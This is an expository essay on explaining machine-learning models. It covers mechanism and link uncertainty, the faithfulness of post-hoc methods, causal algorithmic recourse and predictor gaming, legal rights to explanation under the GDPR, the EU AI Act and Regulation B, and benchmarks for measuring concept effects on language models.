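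Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, thinks that Sullivan credits machine-learning models with too large a role in explanation. Jensen proposes instead that these models show that some variables carry information about others, but that scientists usually don't know the causal mechanism behind this, a gap Jensen calls mechanism uncertainty. On this view, the models resemble phenomenological models, which are well grounded in observation but don't explain what produces the regularities they describe. Charles's law, for example, describes how a gas expands but doesn't explain why.

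Melanoma shows the difference between the two diagnoses. Doctors have excellent evidence that a mole's appearance is related to cancer, so link uncertainty is low. But the network could classify every mole correctly without showing how a tumour comes to look the way it does. Jensen's term seems to describe this gap better.

### Rationalisations or idealised models?

Some critics think model-agnostic methods can't even show scientists how their networks work. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh 2024) reports an objection from Rudin and others that post-hoc methods only approximate a model's behaviour. LIME's linear formula doesn't work the way a neural network does, and it sometimes predicts a different output. According to this objection, the user gets a rationalisation, a plausible story about a decision that came about in some other way.

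The philosopher Fleisher replies that scientists constantly learn from models that misrepresent things. The ideal gas law treats molecules as if they didn't attract one another. Vampire bats share food with others that failed to find any, and a model that assumes an infinite population reproducing asexually still helps to explain how this could evolve among bats that return the favour. These deliberate falsehoods, called idealisations, make a model simple enough to use and let scientists ignore what makes little difference or concentrate on one causal pattern among many. LIME does much the same when it replaces a network with a short formula, greys out most of an image and disregards large changes to the input.

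This is a good answer to the claim that a simplified explanation can never produce understanding, but it doesn't show that any particular explanation does. Physicists know roughly when the ideal gas law fails, but LIME users often don't know how far they can trust the linear formula, which can change with the width they choose. Fleisher concedes that different methods often disagree and that successful uses may still be rare.

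The objection also applies more to some methods than to others. An exact partial dependence curve is an average of the model's own outputs, so it doesn't imitate the model.

Fleisher defends explanations of a network's decisions, such as the refusal of a loan. He regards these explanations as models of models. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, adopt the phrase to show that such an explanation is one step further from the world than the network is.

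### What if the model and the explanation are both perfect?

Oh and Jin write f for the phenomenon, h* for the model that approximates it, and g* for the explanation that approximates the model:

f ← h* ← g*

Reliability is the agreement between a model's predictions and actual outcomes, and faithfulness is the agreement between an explanation and the model. Scientists who explain a model often want to know whether a feature or relation in the explanation belongs to the structure of the phenomenon, by which Oh and Jin mean its causal, mechanistic or counterfactual organisation. Neither reliability nor faithfulness measures this structure, so they argue that no improvement in either can establish a claim about it. They develop the argument through three cases, each with wider agreement between the model and the phenomenon than the last.

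DeGrave and colleagues (2021) trained networks that detected COVID-19 well in chest X-rays not used in training. Saliency maps highlighted the lungs, but also the edges of the images and the markers that label the left or right side of the body. Those markers have nothing to do with the disease. The positive and negative images came from different sources, so a network could do well by recognising the source.

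DeGrave's group tested the hypothesis that the maps suggested. They swapped the markers between positive and negative images, which changed the networks' output far more than swapping random patches of the same size. This confirmed that the networks used the markers. They then tested the networks on images from new hospitals, where the markers should no longer have correlated with the disease, and performance fell by about half.

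The second test showed something about the world as well as the networks, which is that the association with the disease didn't extend beyond the original sources, but it didn't show how COVID-19 affects the lungs. The maps highlighted the markers and the lungs in the same way, and the researchers could tell which was relevant only because they knew where the images came from and what radiologists look for.

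In Oh and Jin's second case, testing a network at new hospitals doesn't help. Suppose that sick patients are always X-rayed in one position and healthy patients in another, everywhere that researchers can look. A network that recognises the position will then make the same predictions as one that recognises the disease, so their test results will be identical. A new hospital would reveal the problem only if it positioned its patients differently, as in the first case.

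A single sick patient positioned like a healthy one would answer the question, but no such patient appears. The researchers could create one by altering an image, or they could find a ward that positions all its patients the same way. But they must already know which signs of disease to add to the image, or where to find a ward in which the usual link between position and illness does not hold.

The third case is a model that is right for every possible input and uses no misleading features. An example is a model of a staircase lamp with a switch at each end of the stairs, which is on when exactly one switch is up. The wiring has two routes for the current, and each of the two switch combinations that light the lamp completes one of them. One network might calculate in two branches that correspond to these routes. Another might code each switch as 0 or 1, subtract one from the other and ignore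 the sign. Both networks are right for all four combinations, but a faithful account of the second would describe a subtraction that does not happen in the wiring.

An electrician who studied the first network would believe something true about the wiring. Oh and Jin argue that her belief would be true by luck, and so wouldn't be knowledge, because she would have had equally good evidence of reliability and faithfulness if she had been given the second network.

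Models commonly work differently from their targets. Sullivan, in *Do ML models represent their targets?*, argues that machine-learning models in science function like highly idealised toy models, which can be useful without resembling what they model. A more detailed explanation wouldn't help the electrician either. Circuit-level analysis traces the calculations inside a network, so it could reveal the subtraction. Oh and Jin accept that it is more informative than a list of important features, but the extra information is about the network.

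### How much does the argument rule out?

The lamp also shows where the conclusion needs care. Model-agnostic methods use only inputs and outputs, so they can't distinguish the two networks and wouldn't reveal a subtraction. They would show that flipping either switch changes whether the lamp is on, which is true of the real lamp. Oh and Jin include causal and counterfactual organisation in what they call structure, but in this case a perfect model gives correct counterfactual claims without revealing the mechanism.

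We can rely on those claims only if we know that the model is also right when somebody sets its inputs by hand. For rents and incomes, observational data couldn't settle this, but data from a randomised experiment could. A model that predicted the results of such an experiment would be evidence of an effect. This is consistent with Oh and Jin's view that structure may enter through the data, the design of the model or the interpretation of its output, but always because researchers contributed knowledge of the phenomenon.

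Some suggest that scientists should build causal assumptions into a model. If a network can use only the signs of lung disease in an X-ray, it can't use the patient's position instead. But the researchers imposed that restriction, so finding it in an explanation of the model isn't a discovery. How the network detects those signs may still be quite different from anything that happens in a lung.

Oh and Jin's argument doesn't rule out purely associational claims, because they exclude predictive regularities from what they mean by structure. Laura's curve for maths grades can be correct if her method fits her question and her network is close to the best possible predictor. But reliability and faithfulness aren't enough even for associational claims. In the blood pressure example, a perfect model and an exact Shapley value still gave the misleading impression that age was related to the disease.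 A researcher also has to choose a calculation whose result answers her question about the patients.

The philosopher Juan Durán gives reliability a larger role. His computational reliabilism holds that a reliable process can justify a belief even if nobody can follow its steps. Oh describes three kinds of evidence for such reliability: how well people designed and maintain the algorithm, how it incorporates scientific theories and holds up to expert assessment, and how scientific communities came to accept it. This is a reasonable answer to a patient like Jack, who may wonder whether to believe a diagnosis that no one can trace. He has a reason to believe it if the algorithm has a good record with patients like him. Oh and Jin agree that reliability can justify believing predictions, but they think claims about mechanisms need more than reliability.

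A reliabilist could extend the idea and ask how often the whole procedure gets mechanisms right. Suppose scientists in some field had tested 100 causes suggested by explanations of accurate models and found that 80 were real. The next suggestion would seem to deserve some confidence before anyone tested it, but that confidence would come from the 100 earlier tests.

Systems whose structure is already known can provide a similar record with less effort, as FADO's simulated worlds did. But a good record in one kind of system may not carry over to another, as FADO's mistake about the leaked column shows.

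### From an explanation to a hypothesis

Oh and Jin argue against what they call the strong reading of an explanation, on which it describes how the phenomenon actually works. They accept a weak reading, on which it offers a how-possibly explanation or a hypothesis to investigate. In their view, even a hypothesis should fit existing theory, agree with evidence from systems whose structure is known, or at least be testable on the phenomenon. The last condition alone is easy to meet, since researchers could test almost any feature. They rely on theory to judge that lung tissue is worth testing and the markers on the film are not.

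Researchers can't expect the model to supply theory from their field. *Machine learning and theory-ladenness* (2026) argues that people who build machine-learning models for science mostly do so without regard to theories of the field where they will use them.

Philosophers of science often distinguish between the context of discovery, in which scientists form a hypothesis, and the context of justification, in which they test it. This distinction suggests that opacity matters less in discovery. According to *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022), deep networks are fully transparent in a purely mathematical sense, but we can't know which algorithm a network implements because the algorithm develops during training. If a network only suggests a hypothesis, and an experiment then confirms it, confidence in the result doesn't have to depend on that algorithm.

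However, scientists first have to work out the hypothesis. Boge and Mosig respond to Sullivan that the link between a model and a phenomenon may be broken both because the phenomenon is unknown and because nobody knows what the network has learned. They therefore want explanations of what a network finds in the data that allows it to succeed. Such explanations matter less for melanoma, where doctors know what a suspicious mole looks like, than for a disease that nobody understands. For such a disease, scientists can't test what the network has found until they know what it is.

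Jill is further along than that, because her queries gave her a specific candidate cause, Jack's heart rate. She could ask a physiologist whether a fast heart could plausibly contribute to the disease. She could also look for patients whose hearts are slow for an unrelated reason, such as a migraine drug, and check whether they develop the disease less often.

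## What does a person affected by an automated decision need explained?

Jill can treat an explanation as a hypothesis and take her time testing it, but an applicant whose bank has just refused her a loan has more pressing questions: why the system refused, whether the refusal was justified, and what she should do now.

When a bank's automated system refuses someone a loan, her question "Why did the system refuse?" is about the model. Anyone with query access can start to answer it, even if the model is bad at predicting who repays. "Was the refusal justified?" also depends on the world, for example on whether the bank's record of her is correct and whether applicants like her fail to repay. "What should I do now?" depends on the effects of her actions. If she is considering changing jobs, she first needs to know what that would do to the rest of her finances, and then how the model would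 score the result.

König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, distinguish explanations for contesting a decision from explanations for *recourse*, which means reversing an unfavourable decision through one's own actions. To contest a decision, a person needs to see the model's actual grounds for it as completely as possible. A recommendation for recourse can leave out most of the model, but it must account for what the person can do and what those actions would cause.

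In one of their examples, an event turns a woman away because a model predicts a high Covid risk from her country of origin. The country doesn't cause the risk and is only associated with the type of vaccine people received. The explanation "If you came from another country, your predicted risk would have been lower" gives her a good reason to complain, but it is useless as advice.

### Was the refusal justified?

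Buchholz imagines an applicant, Anne, who believes that a bank refused her a loan because her salary is too low. In fact, the salary on her application had transposed digits. The bank could truthfully tell her that the model would have approved the loan at a higher salary. She has to compare the recorded salary with her actual one to discover that the refusal was a mistake.

A decision may be unjustified even when the record is correct and the prediction is accurate. Mukundan and colleagues describe a hiring system that predicts how long employees will stay in a job. An employer sees a low prediction for an applicant, concludes that she isn't diligent, and rejects her. Even if the system predicts well, it doesn't measure diligence, since people also leave over bad working conditions or for better offers. The employer would have to justify applying a pattern found among other people to this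 applicant, treating it as a fact about her character, and rejecting her because of it.

The recorded outcomes can also be unrepresentative. Employers mostly see the performance of people they hired, and banks only see repayments from people who got loans. A system's good record with those people doesn't show that it is right about the people it rejects.

In another of their examples, a university predicts students' performance from standardised test scores. The scores partly reflect the quality of a student's schooling, which may also improve performance in other ways. Suppose performance equals 1 × test score + 0.5 × schooling plus noise, with both features measured in standard deviations and correlated at 0.6. A linear model that uses only the test scores will give them a coefficient of 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.3, because the scores also carry information about schooling.

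For a student one standard deviation below average, the marginal Shapley value of the test score is therefore −1.3. This value describes the model accurately, and the model may predict well, but 0.3 of it comes from what her score indicates about her school. If the university takes the prediction as a measure of her capacity to learn, it judges her partly on opportunities she lacked.

Mukundan and colleagues therefore want institutions to write down the exact claim a decision relies on, with the evidence for it and its limits. If the evidence doesn't support the claim, the institution should narrow or withdraw it, or reconsider the decisions it affected. An explanation of the model can help, for instance by showing that the model uses test scores but not schooling, though someone who knows about schools still has to say why that matters.

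### Why a counterfactual is not yet advice

Beckers adapted his loan example from *Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020), which describes an applicant with a salary of $75,000 and a bank balance of $25,000. The bank requires that her salary plus five times her balance reach $225,000. Her total is $200,000, so the bank refuses her the loan.

A counterfactual explanation can give a rejected loan applicant two options. The model would approve her loan if she had a salary of $100,000 and the same balance, or a balance of $30,000 and the same salary.

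Now suppose that people in her position save 30% of their salary. The applicant's balance will then rise if she earns more. To find out what a raise of $10,000 would do, we can calculate in three steps:

1. Work out what is particular to her. Thirty percent of $75,000 is $22,500, so she has $2,500 more than her salary would suggest.
2. Set her salary to $85,000.
3. Recalculate her balance. Thirty percent of $85,000 is $25,500, and with her extra $2,500 she has $28,000.

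Her total is now $85,000 + 5 × $28,000 = $225,000, which is enough. The raise in the counterfactual was 33%, but she needs only 13%. If she earned $100,000, her balance would grow to $32,500 and her total would be $262,500, well above the threshold. She would have the counterfactual's combination of $100,000 and $25,000 only if she spent the extra savings.

The only problem in this case is that the counterfactual requires too much, but a person can also do what a counterfactual suggests and still get the same decision. Karimi and colleagues imagine rice growers who learn that a higher paddy would improve their predicted yield. But the air is about 1 °C colder for every 100 metres of altitude, which may cancel the gain. Similarly, an applicant who finds a better-paid job raises her income but also resets her length of employment.

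Karimi and colleagues prove that changing just the features a counterfactual lists will in general produce the record it describes only if those features don't affect any others. Otherwise, the applicant would also have to keep the affected features from changing, which may be difficult or impossible. They propose searching for the easiest *action* that would reverse the decision, using a causal model to work out its consequences.

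Thinking in terms of actions also clarifies what an applicant can change. She can't change her race, and she can change her credit score only indirectly, for example by paying off debts. She can add to her bank balance directly, but the result depends on how she does it. If she borrows from her family and keeps saving as before, the loan adds to her usual savings.

The test of the method used some of the features in a set of German credit data. For a 32-year-old man who had asked for $1,938 over 24 months, the counterfactual recommendation was to be six years older. The causal recommendation was to wait one year and borrow $800 less, which would also shorten the repayment period to 22 months. By the study's measure, this took 42% less effort. For 50 refused applicants, the counterfactual recommendations required on average 39% more effort than the causal ones with one type of model and 65%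 more with another.

The direction of this result follows from their proof that, if the causal model is correct, the easiest action can't take more effort than a feasible counterfactual one. The size of the difference depends on how they measured effort and on causal equations they fitted by linear regression. The $85,000 figure has a similar weakness because it assumes that the applicant will keep saving at the usual rate, which might be difficult if a better-paid job is in a more expensive city.

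### Changing the prediction or changing the outcome

The raise gets the applicant a loan, but the method doesn't test whether the raise makes her more likely to repay. König and colleagues call a reversed decision *acceptance* and a real change in the outcome *improvement*. An action that leads to acceptance without improvement games the predictor.

Their main example is a hospital that admits visitors without a recent test only if a model predicts that they don't have Covid. In a simple version, half of the visitors are vaccinated. Among the vaccinated, 91% are free of Covid, compared with 9% of the unvaccinated. Symptoms appear in 95% of visitors with Covid and 5% of those without it.

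An unvaccinated visitor with symptoms has a 0.5% probability of being free of Covid. If she hides her symptoms with cough drops, her record matches those of unvaccinated visitors without symptoms, 65% of whom are free of Covid. An accurate model will therefore let her in, though her probability of being free of Covid is still 0.5%. Both a counterfactual explanation and Karimi's causal method could recommend the cough drops. The causal method accounts for how features affect each other, but it is still designed to change the prediction.

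König and colleagues instead search for the easiest action that brings about the desired *outcome* with at least a chosen probability, so they only recommend changing causes of the outcome, such as vaccination. They compared this with counterfactual explanations on four simulated data sets whose true causal model they knew. The table shows what happened to people who followed the advice when the required probability of improvement was 95%. The first figure in each cell is for counterfactual explanations and the second for their improvement-focused method.

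| Data set | Outcome improved | Model accepted them | Refitted models accepted them | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All features are causes | 41% / 95% | 100% / 100% | 60% / 99% | 3.1 / 4.1 |
| One feature is an effect | 17% / 96% | 98% / 98% | 67% / 98% | 2.3 / 3.3 |
| Programming skill | 0% / 98% | 100% / 98% | 76% / 98% | 1.3 / 11.2 |
| Covid screening | 0% / 95% | 100% / 95% | 100% / 95% | 0.6 / 2.0 |

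In the data on programming skill, an employer uses applicants' degree, experience and profile on GitHub, a website where programmers publish code, to predict whether they are senior programmers. Applicants who followed the counterfactual explanations would improve their profile, for example by adding contributions, and the employer would then hire people who were no more skilled than before. Applicants who followed the improvement-focused method's recommendations would get a degree or gain experience, which is much more work.

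Even when every feature was a cause, only 41% of the people who followed a counterfactual improved. The search stops as soon as the predicted probability crosses the 50% threshold, so at best about half of these people could be expected to have the good outcome. Karimi's causal method did about as badly, with improvement rates of 43% to 49% when all features were causes, 19% to 25% when one was an effect, and at most 1% in the other two data sets.

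The refitted models are trained on the same data as the original and have similar accuracy. König and colleagues write that such models are unlikely to accept people who follow counterfactual advice, but in their tables the refitted models accepted between 60% and 100% of them. In the Covid data, they accepted everyone who followed the advice although nobody had improved, presumably because the models had all learned to rely on the same symptoms.

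Retraining on new data could be a greater risk. If all visitors took cough drops, having no symptoms would no longer be evidence that a visitor was free of Covid. A new model would give unvaccinated visitors a 9% probability of being free of Covid and reject them. An applicant who spends money on gaming the model may therefore find that it no longer helps when she reapplies. If the institution promises to accept her anyway, it commits to a decision it knows to be wrong.

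Improvement, on the other hand, should convince any accurate model. For the kinds of predictor that König and colleagues propose, they show that if an action leads to improvement with probability γ and the model accepts people above a threshold t, the probability of acceptance is at least

(γ − t) / (1 − t).

With γ = 0.95 and t = 0.5, this is 0.9.

The applicant may still prefer to improve her GitHub profile, because that takes an evening or two and a degree takes years. König and colleagues accept that gaming a predictor may be justified if the predictor is used for a morally questionable purpose. But somebody who asks for advice should know whether following it would make her better qualified or only change the prediction.

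An institution could also change the model so that gaming it is less effective. In the hospital example, the model would rely less on symptoms and would be somewhat less accurate. In *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026) design the model and the advice together. They observe that applicants who follow advice change the data on which a lender will train its next model. If the advice is to open dummy credit card accounts, the number of accounts soon stops predicting repayment, and the lender has to start again.

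Avasarala and colleagues therefore look for a *stable* model, one the lender would get again if it retrained on applicants who had followed the model's advice. Their method repeatedly predicts how applicants will respond, updates both their features and their true outcomes with a causal model, and retrains. They prove that this process converges to a stable model if, among other conditions, people don't respond too strongly, which is more likely when changes are hard to make. They report that, on semi-synthetic and real credit data, models that took causal effects into account gave people less reason to manipulate features that don't cause the outcome. The theory covers linear scores and assumes the lender knows the strength of every causal effect.

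### When nobody knows the causal relations

A lender rarely has such causal knowledge. But a lender who ignores causes and presents ordinary counterfactuals as advice is still making causal assumptions. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera point out that the advice works only if features don't affect each other, or if people can hold the affected features fixed without effort. Both assumptions are usually less plausible than a rough causal diagram.

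A causal diagram isn't enough to guarantee that an action will work for a particular person. In *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge*, Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020) prove that if the action affects other features, a guarantee generally requires the exact equations behind the diagram. Data can't confirm these equations, even if it comes from experiments.

Suppose, for example, that half of all applicants keep a budget, whether or not they have taken a finance course. The course might have no effect on anyone, or it might reverse everyone's habits, so that those who would have kept a budget stop and the others start. In either case, a randomised trial would find that 50% of each group keep a budget. But for an applicant who hasn't taken the course and doesn't keep a budget, the course is useless in the first case and certain to work in the second.

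With a correct diagram and no hidden confounders, an adviser can still estimate how an action works on average among people who resemble the applicant in the features the action doesn't affect. König and colleagues suggest giving her this estimate as a probability, for example that among people with her postcode, vaccination leads to acceptance in at least a certain share of cases. The paper on imperfect causal knowledge also proposes a safety margin, which requires the expected score after the action to exceed the threshold of 0.5 by a chosen multiple of the score's standard deviation. If the multiple is 2, an action with an expected score of 0.6 is acceptable when the standard deviation is 0.04 but not when it is 0.08. In the paper's experiments, methods that relied on a single best guess of the equations often recommended actions that failed or required more effort than necessary.

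If the diagram is unknown as well, observational data generally can't show what an action would do, as the two worlds with identical incomes and rents illustrated. An adviser can still report what the model does with a changed record, as long as she doesn't present it as a recommendation. A lender that wants to give advice could offer it to randomly chosen applicants, then check whether they repay more often than the others. This would measure the average effect of the advice without requiring a diagram.

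### What the law asks for

European and US laws give applicants rights to an explanation, mostly of why the system refused them. Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them, and about the expected consequences. It does not require guidance on what to change.

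A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice ruled in case C-203/22 that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles by which Dun & Bradstreet had actually used the customer's data to reach the result. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. If the firm claims that the information is a trade secret, it must submit the information to a court or supervisory authority, which weighs the interests on both sides.

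The Court added that it could be sufficient to tell people to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual about the model, so the statement about a $100,000 salary in the loan example would qualify, even though $85,000 is enough in practice. Such a statement still serves the Court's purpose, because the Court links the right to an explanation to the right to contest an automated decision, and an applicant like Anne could use the statement to notice that the bank had her salary wrong.

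Article 86 of the EU AI Act covers decisions that an organisation bases on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. It applies even if a human makes the final decision. Anyone significantly harmed by such a decision can ask what role the system played in the procedure and what the main elements of the decision were. This is closer to asking for the main reasons than for the system's logic, and it doesn't include advice.

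Under the original Act, Article 86 was to apply from 2 August 2026. The 2026 Omnibus, which amends the Act, postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those requirements, so its date may not have moved. But it covers only systems that count as high-risk under that other chapter, so applicants who invoke it before December 2027 may face a dispute about whether it applies to them yet.

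The AI Act addresses whether a prediction is justified mainly through duties that companies owe to regulators and to the organisations that use their systems. Article 10, as Mukundan and colleagues note, requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their assumptions about what the data measure, but a refused applicant doesn't automatically get to see the result.

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require lenders to give applicants they refuse the specific principal reasons, either in the notice of refusal or on request. In 2022, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau published a circular stating that lenders can't avoid this duty by using an algorithm too complex for them to understand. The bureau withdrew dozens of guidance documents in May 2025, but the duty comes from the statute and the regulation, so it doesn't depend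 on the circular's status.

The official commentary on Regulation B clearly requires reasons that describe the model. The reasons a lender gives must relate only to factors the system actually scored, and the lender must disclose them even if the applicant can't see how they relate to creditworthiness. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it may write "length of residence" without saying that the residence was too short.

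The commentary accepts several ways of choosing the reasons. A lender can pick the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average of all applicants. If the score is a sum of points for separate factors, these shortfalls are the marginal Shapley values. Conditional Shapley values would be risky because they can assign a nonzero value to a factor that the system never scored, as they did with rent. The commentary also allows lenders to compare the applicant with applicants who only just passed, which can produce different reasons for the same refusal.

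In the population that Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera simulated, the average salary is $100,000 and the average balance is $30,000. Their applicant scores 25,000 points below average on salary and another 25,000 below on balance, where each dollar counts five times as much. Her notice could therefore list "income" and "savings" as equally important reasons. Both would be correct, but she would not learn from them that a $10,000 raise would be enough to change the decision.

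## What is being explained when the black box is a language model?

Regulation B is written for credit systems that score separate factors, such as income or length of residence. A lender could instead give an applicant's letter to a large language model (LLM), a system trained to continue text, and ask it whether to approve the loan. A letter isn't already divided into separate factors, so somebody has to decide what counts as a factor before anyone can report which factors mattered.

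Many organisations can reach a language model only through an interface that accepts and returns text. Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond Technocratic XAI* that doctors, bankers and the people affected by their decisions often face opaque systems from third parties, and so depend on explanation methods that need only inputs and outputs. LIME and Kernel SHAP, two such methods, often take hundreds of queries, and their results may be less faithful than those of methods with access to the model's internals.

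### Words, samples and versions

LIME handles text by deleting words, which can turn "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" into "Excellent lobster and decor, but waiter", a phrase nobody would write. Like the pregnant men in Hooker and Mentch's example, such fragments may show little about how the model treats realistic inputs. People also rarely want to know about single words. A restaurant owner might ask how much the service mattered, and a review can describe the service in many ways.

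Language models' outputs are also hard to explain because the models usually pick each word at random from a probability distribution. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 100 times which of two candidates was better qualified to be a nurse, and it chose the woman 74% of the time. At that rate, asking the same question twice would produce different answers about 38% of the time (2 × 0.74 × 0.26). An investigator who edits the question and gets a different answer therefore needs many more runs to tell whether the edit caused the change. The position paper *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) accordingly argues against treating single runs as definitive evidence about whether an explanation is faithful.

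Providers may also replace the model behind an interface, so an effect measured last year may come from a model that users can no longer query. It helps to report the exact version, as Matton and colleagues do.

### The effect of a concept

Instead of words, researchers can ask about concepts, meaning properties that a reader recognises in a text, such as praise for the service. Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022), in *CEBaB*, define the effect of a concept C on a model f for one review x as

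E[f(X) | do(C = c′), U = u] − f(x),

where u stands for everything else about the situation in which somebody wrote the review. In words, we take the output for the review that the same person would have written if the service had been good, and subtract the output for the review she actually wrote. Averaging over many reviews gives a global effect. The estimand is explicit about its target, which is the model's output.

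We can't estimate this effect by comparing reviews that praise the service with reviews that criticise it. Suppose a model starts at 1 star, adds 2 if the review praises the food and adds 1 if it praises the service. Well-run restaurants tend to have both good food and good service. Say 80% of the reviews that praise the service also praise the food, compared with 30% of the reviews that criticise the service. The average predictions are then 3.6 and 1.6 stars, a difference of 2, although praise for the service adds only 1. Good management is a confounder here, like the plan to cook pasta in the example of the salt and the colander.

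Unlimited queries don't remove this problem. An investigator can change an entry in a table by overwriting it, but to change the service described in a review, she needs to know what else would have been different. If polite waiters would also have made the room seem more pleasant, perhaps the new review should praise the ambiance too. She therefore needs a causal description of how reviews come about, even though she only wants to explain a model.

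### Reviews rewritten by people

Abraham and colleagues paid crowdworkers to write the missing reviews. The workers edited 2,299 reviews from the booking site OpenTable to make the food, service, ambiance or noise good, bad or unmentioned, for instance by turning a rude waiter into a friendly one. They tried to keep everything else the same. The resulting collection has 15,089 texts, including the originals. Five people labelled each text for the four concepts and gave it one to five stars. For 99% of the edits, the majority label matched what the editor was aiming for.

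Researchers can run a model on both versions of a review to measure the effect of the edit, then compare that effect with an explanation method's estimate. Abraham and colleagues tested six published methods this way. They called all six model-agnostic, but four needed the model's weights or control over its training. Their baseline estimate was the difference between the model's outputs on the original review and on another unedited review with the desired combination of concepts. In the main test, on a classifier built from the language model BERT, no method clearly beat this baseline and only two matched it on any measure. The methods that did worse included ConceptSHAP, which computes Shapley values for concepts, and the simple comparison of averages from the star example.

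The same data show how the classifier differs from human readers. The table gives the average change in stars when a concept goes from negative to positive.

| Concept | Readers' ratings | BERT's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 |
| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

Abraham and colleagues conclude that the classifier has captured the real-world effects. The effects are in the same order, but the classifier reacts to service 45% more strongly than readers do, so a faithful explanation has to give 1.42. The "real world" in this comparison is also rather narrow, because the first column shows how editing a text changes the rating that crowdworkers give it. It doesn't show how many more stars a diner would have awarded if the waiter had been polite.

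### Reviews rewritten by a language model

Human edits are expensive, so Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*, used ChatGPT to write the counterfactuals instead. The prompt specifies the concept to change and the confounders to hold fixed. It can also list mediators, which are concepts that the changed concept affects, and allow them to vary. Holding the mediators fixed as well would isolate the direct effect. In either case, the analyst has to supply the causal diagram first.

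The test on CEBaB covered five sentiment models and 24 kinds of change. Error was the average of three distances between the estimated and the measured effect. Writing a new review with a prompt that included a few examples gave an error of 0.30. A small model trained on human edits did slightly better, at 0.28. The best method that looked for a matching review instead of writing one had an error of 0.52, and picking a random review with the desired value of the concept had an error of 0.66. Matching was up to 1,000 times faster than writing.

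Gat and colleagues call a method *order-faithful* if it ranks one change above another exactly when the first has a larger causal effect on the output. They also prove that any method that uses only observed data fails this test in some case, because a hidden confounder can reverse the true order without changing the observed data, as in Worlds A and B. According to the theorem, counterfactual methods are always order-faithful. But that part of the proof treats the expected output for an approximate counterfactual as equal to the output under a real intervention, which may not hold for texts written by ChatGPT.

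### A benchmark with known causes

A more recent benchmark gives some reason for doubt. Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, invented the process that produces the texts, so they know what causes what. They wrote causal models for three kinds of text: interviews with nurses about workplace violence, posts on a medical forum, and personal statements by job applicants. Each counterfactual takes four steps:

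1. Draw values for at least eight concepts from the causal model, and have GPT-4o turn them into a text, guided by a persona and a template.
2. Change one concept and keep the persona, the template and all the random noise.
3. Recalculate every concept that the changed one affects.
4. Have GPT-4o write the text again. GPT-4o doesn't choose words at random in either round, since differences due to chance would otherwise look like effects.

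The study compared eight explanation methods on five models. The table shows results for three of the methods, averaged over models and data sets. The last column is the share of comparisons in which a method put two effects in the right order, so guessing would score about 0.5.

| Method | Error | Right order |
|---|---|---|
| Matching with a model trained on the same task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Matching on predicted concepts | 0.44 | 0.69 |
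| Counterfactuals written by an LLM | 0.55 | 0.49 |

This reverses the result on CEBaB. Toker and colleagues suggest that language models did well there because they imitate human editors well, and human edits were the standard. In LIBERTy, the standard is a text generated by the invented process, and matching also draws its candidates from that process.

The two benchmarks define the counterfactual text differently, so it would be hasty to conclude that matching is better. CEBaB's editors worked from the original review and tried to change only one concept, although they often had to rewrite a good deal to do so. GPT-4o writes the whole text again from the new concept values and may phrase unrelated passages differently. Any resulting change in the explained model's output then counts as part of the concept's effect.

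The personal statements show that the choice can matter a lot. In that causal model, gender affects an applicant's quality only through other concepts, such as education and work experience, so changing the gender can also change the degree and jobs in the statement. An auditor who suspects discrimination would probably want to change the gender but keep the degree and jobs fixed. Both procedures measure a causal effect of gender on the language model's output, and one effect can be zero when the other isn't.

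### Causes of a diagnosis and causes of a disease

In the forum posts, the disease causes the symptoms. Intervening on a patient's headache changes the post and may lead a model to predict a different disease, but the patient still has the same one. Headache had an average effect of 0.37 on GPT-4o's output, measured by adding up the changes in the probabilities of all the diseases, although by construction it has no effect on the disease itself.

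In the other two data sets, the concepts do affect the outcome. In the nurse interviews, the true effect of age is 1.15. Age had an effect of 1.05 on the predictions of a small Qwen model that Toker and colleagues trained on these data, and 0.30 on those of GPT-4o, which they didn't train on them. They think GPT-4o's low sensitivity to demographic concepts is probably due to later training against bias. The figures only partly support this, since the nurses' race affected GPT-4o's predictions more than any other model's (0.72, when the true effect is 0.48). GPT-4o also couldn't have learned the invented equations, so departing from them isn't a mistake. Toker and colleagues say their causal models aren't meant to mirror the world, and we would learn nothing about real nurses even from a model that matched them perfectly.

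CEBaB and LIBERTy describe how concepts lead to a text and the text to a prediction. The diagrams in *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs* (Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) instead start from the text and show how the concepts that an LLM perceives in it lead to the prediction. In one test, which used LIBERTy's medical posts, an arrow between light sensitivity and a predicted migraine could by design only point towards the prediction, although in patients migraine causes the sensitivity. Both directions can be correct, because one describes the LLM and the other describes the illness.

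The method's description of the LLM can be incomplete. The same LLM proposes the concepts, labels the texts and writes the altered versions, and the method assumes that a text affects the prediction only through these concepts. If the LLM's predictions also depend on something it doesn't list, such as spelling mistakes, the diagram will leave that out.

### Do stated reasons match measured effects?

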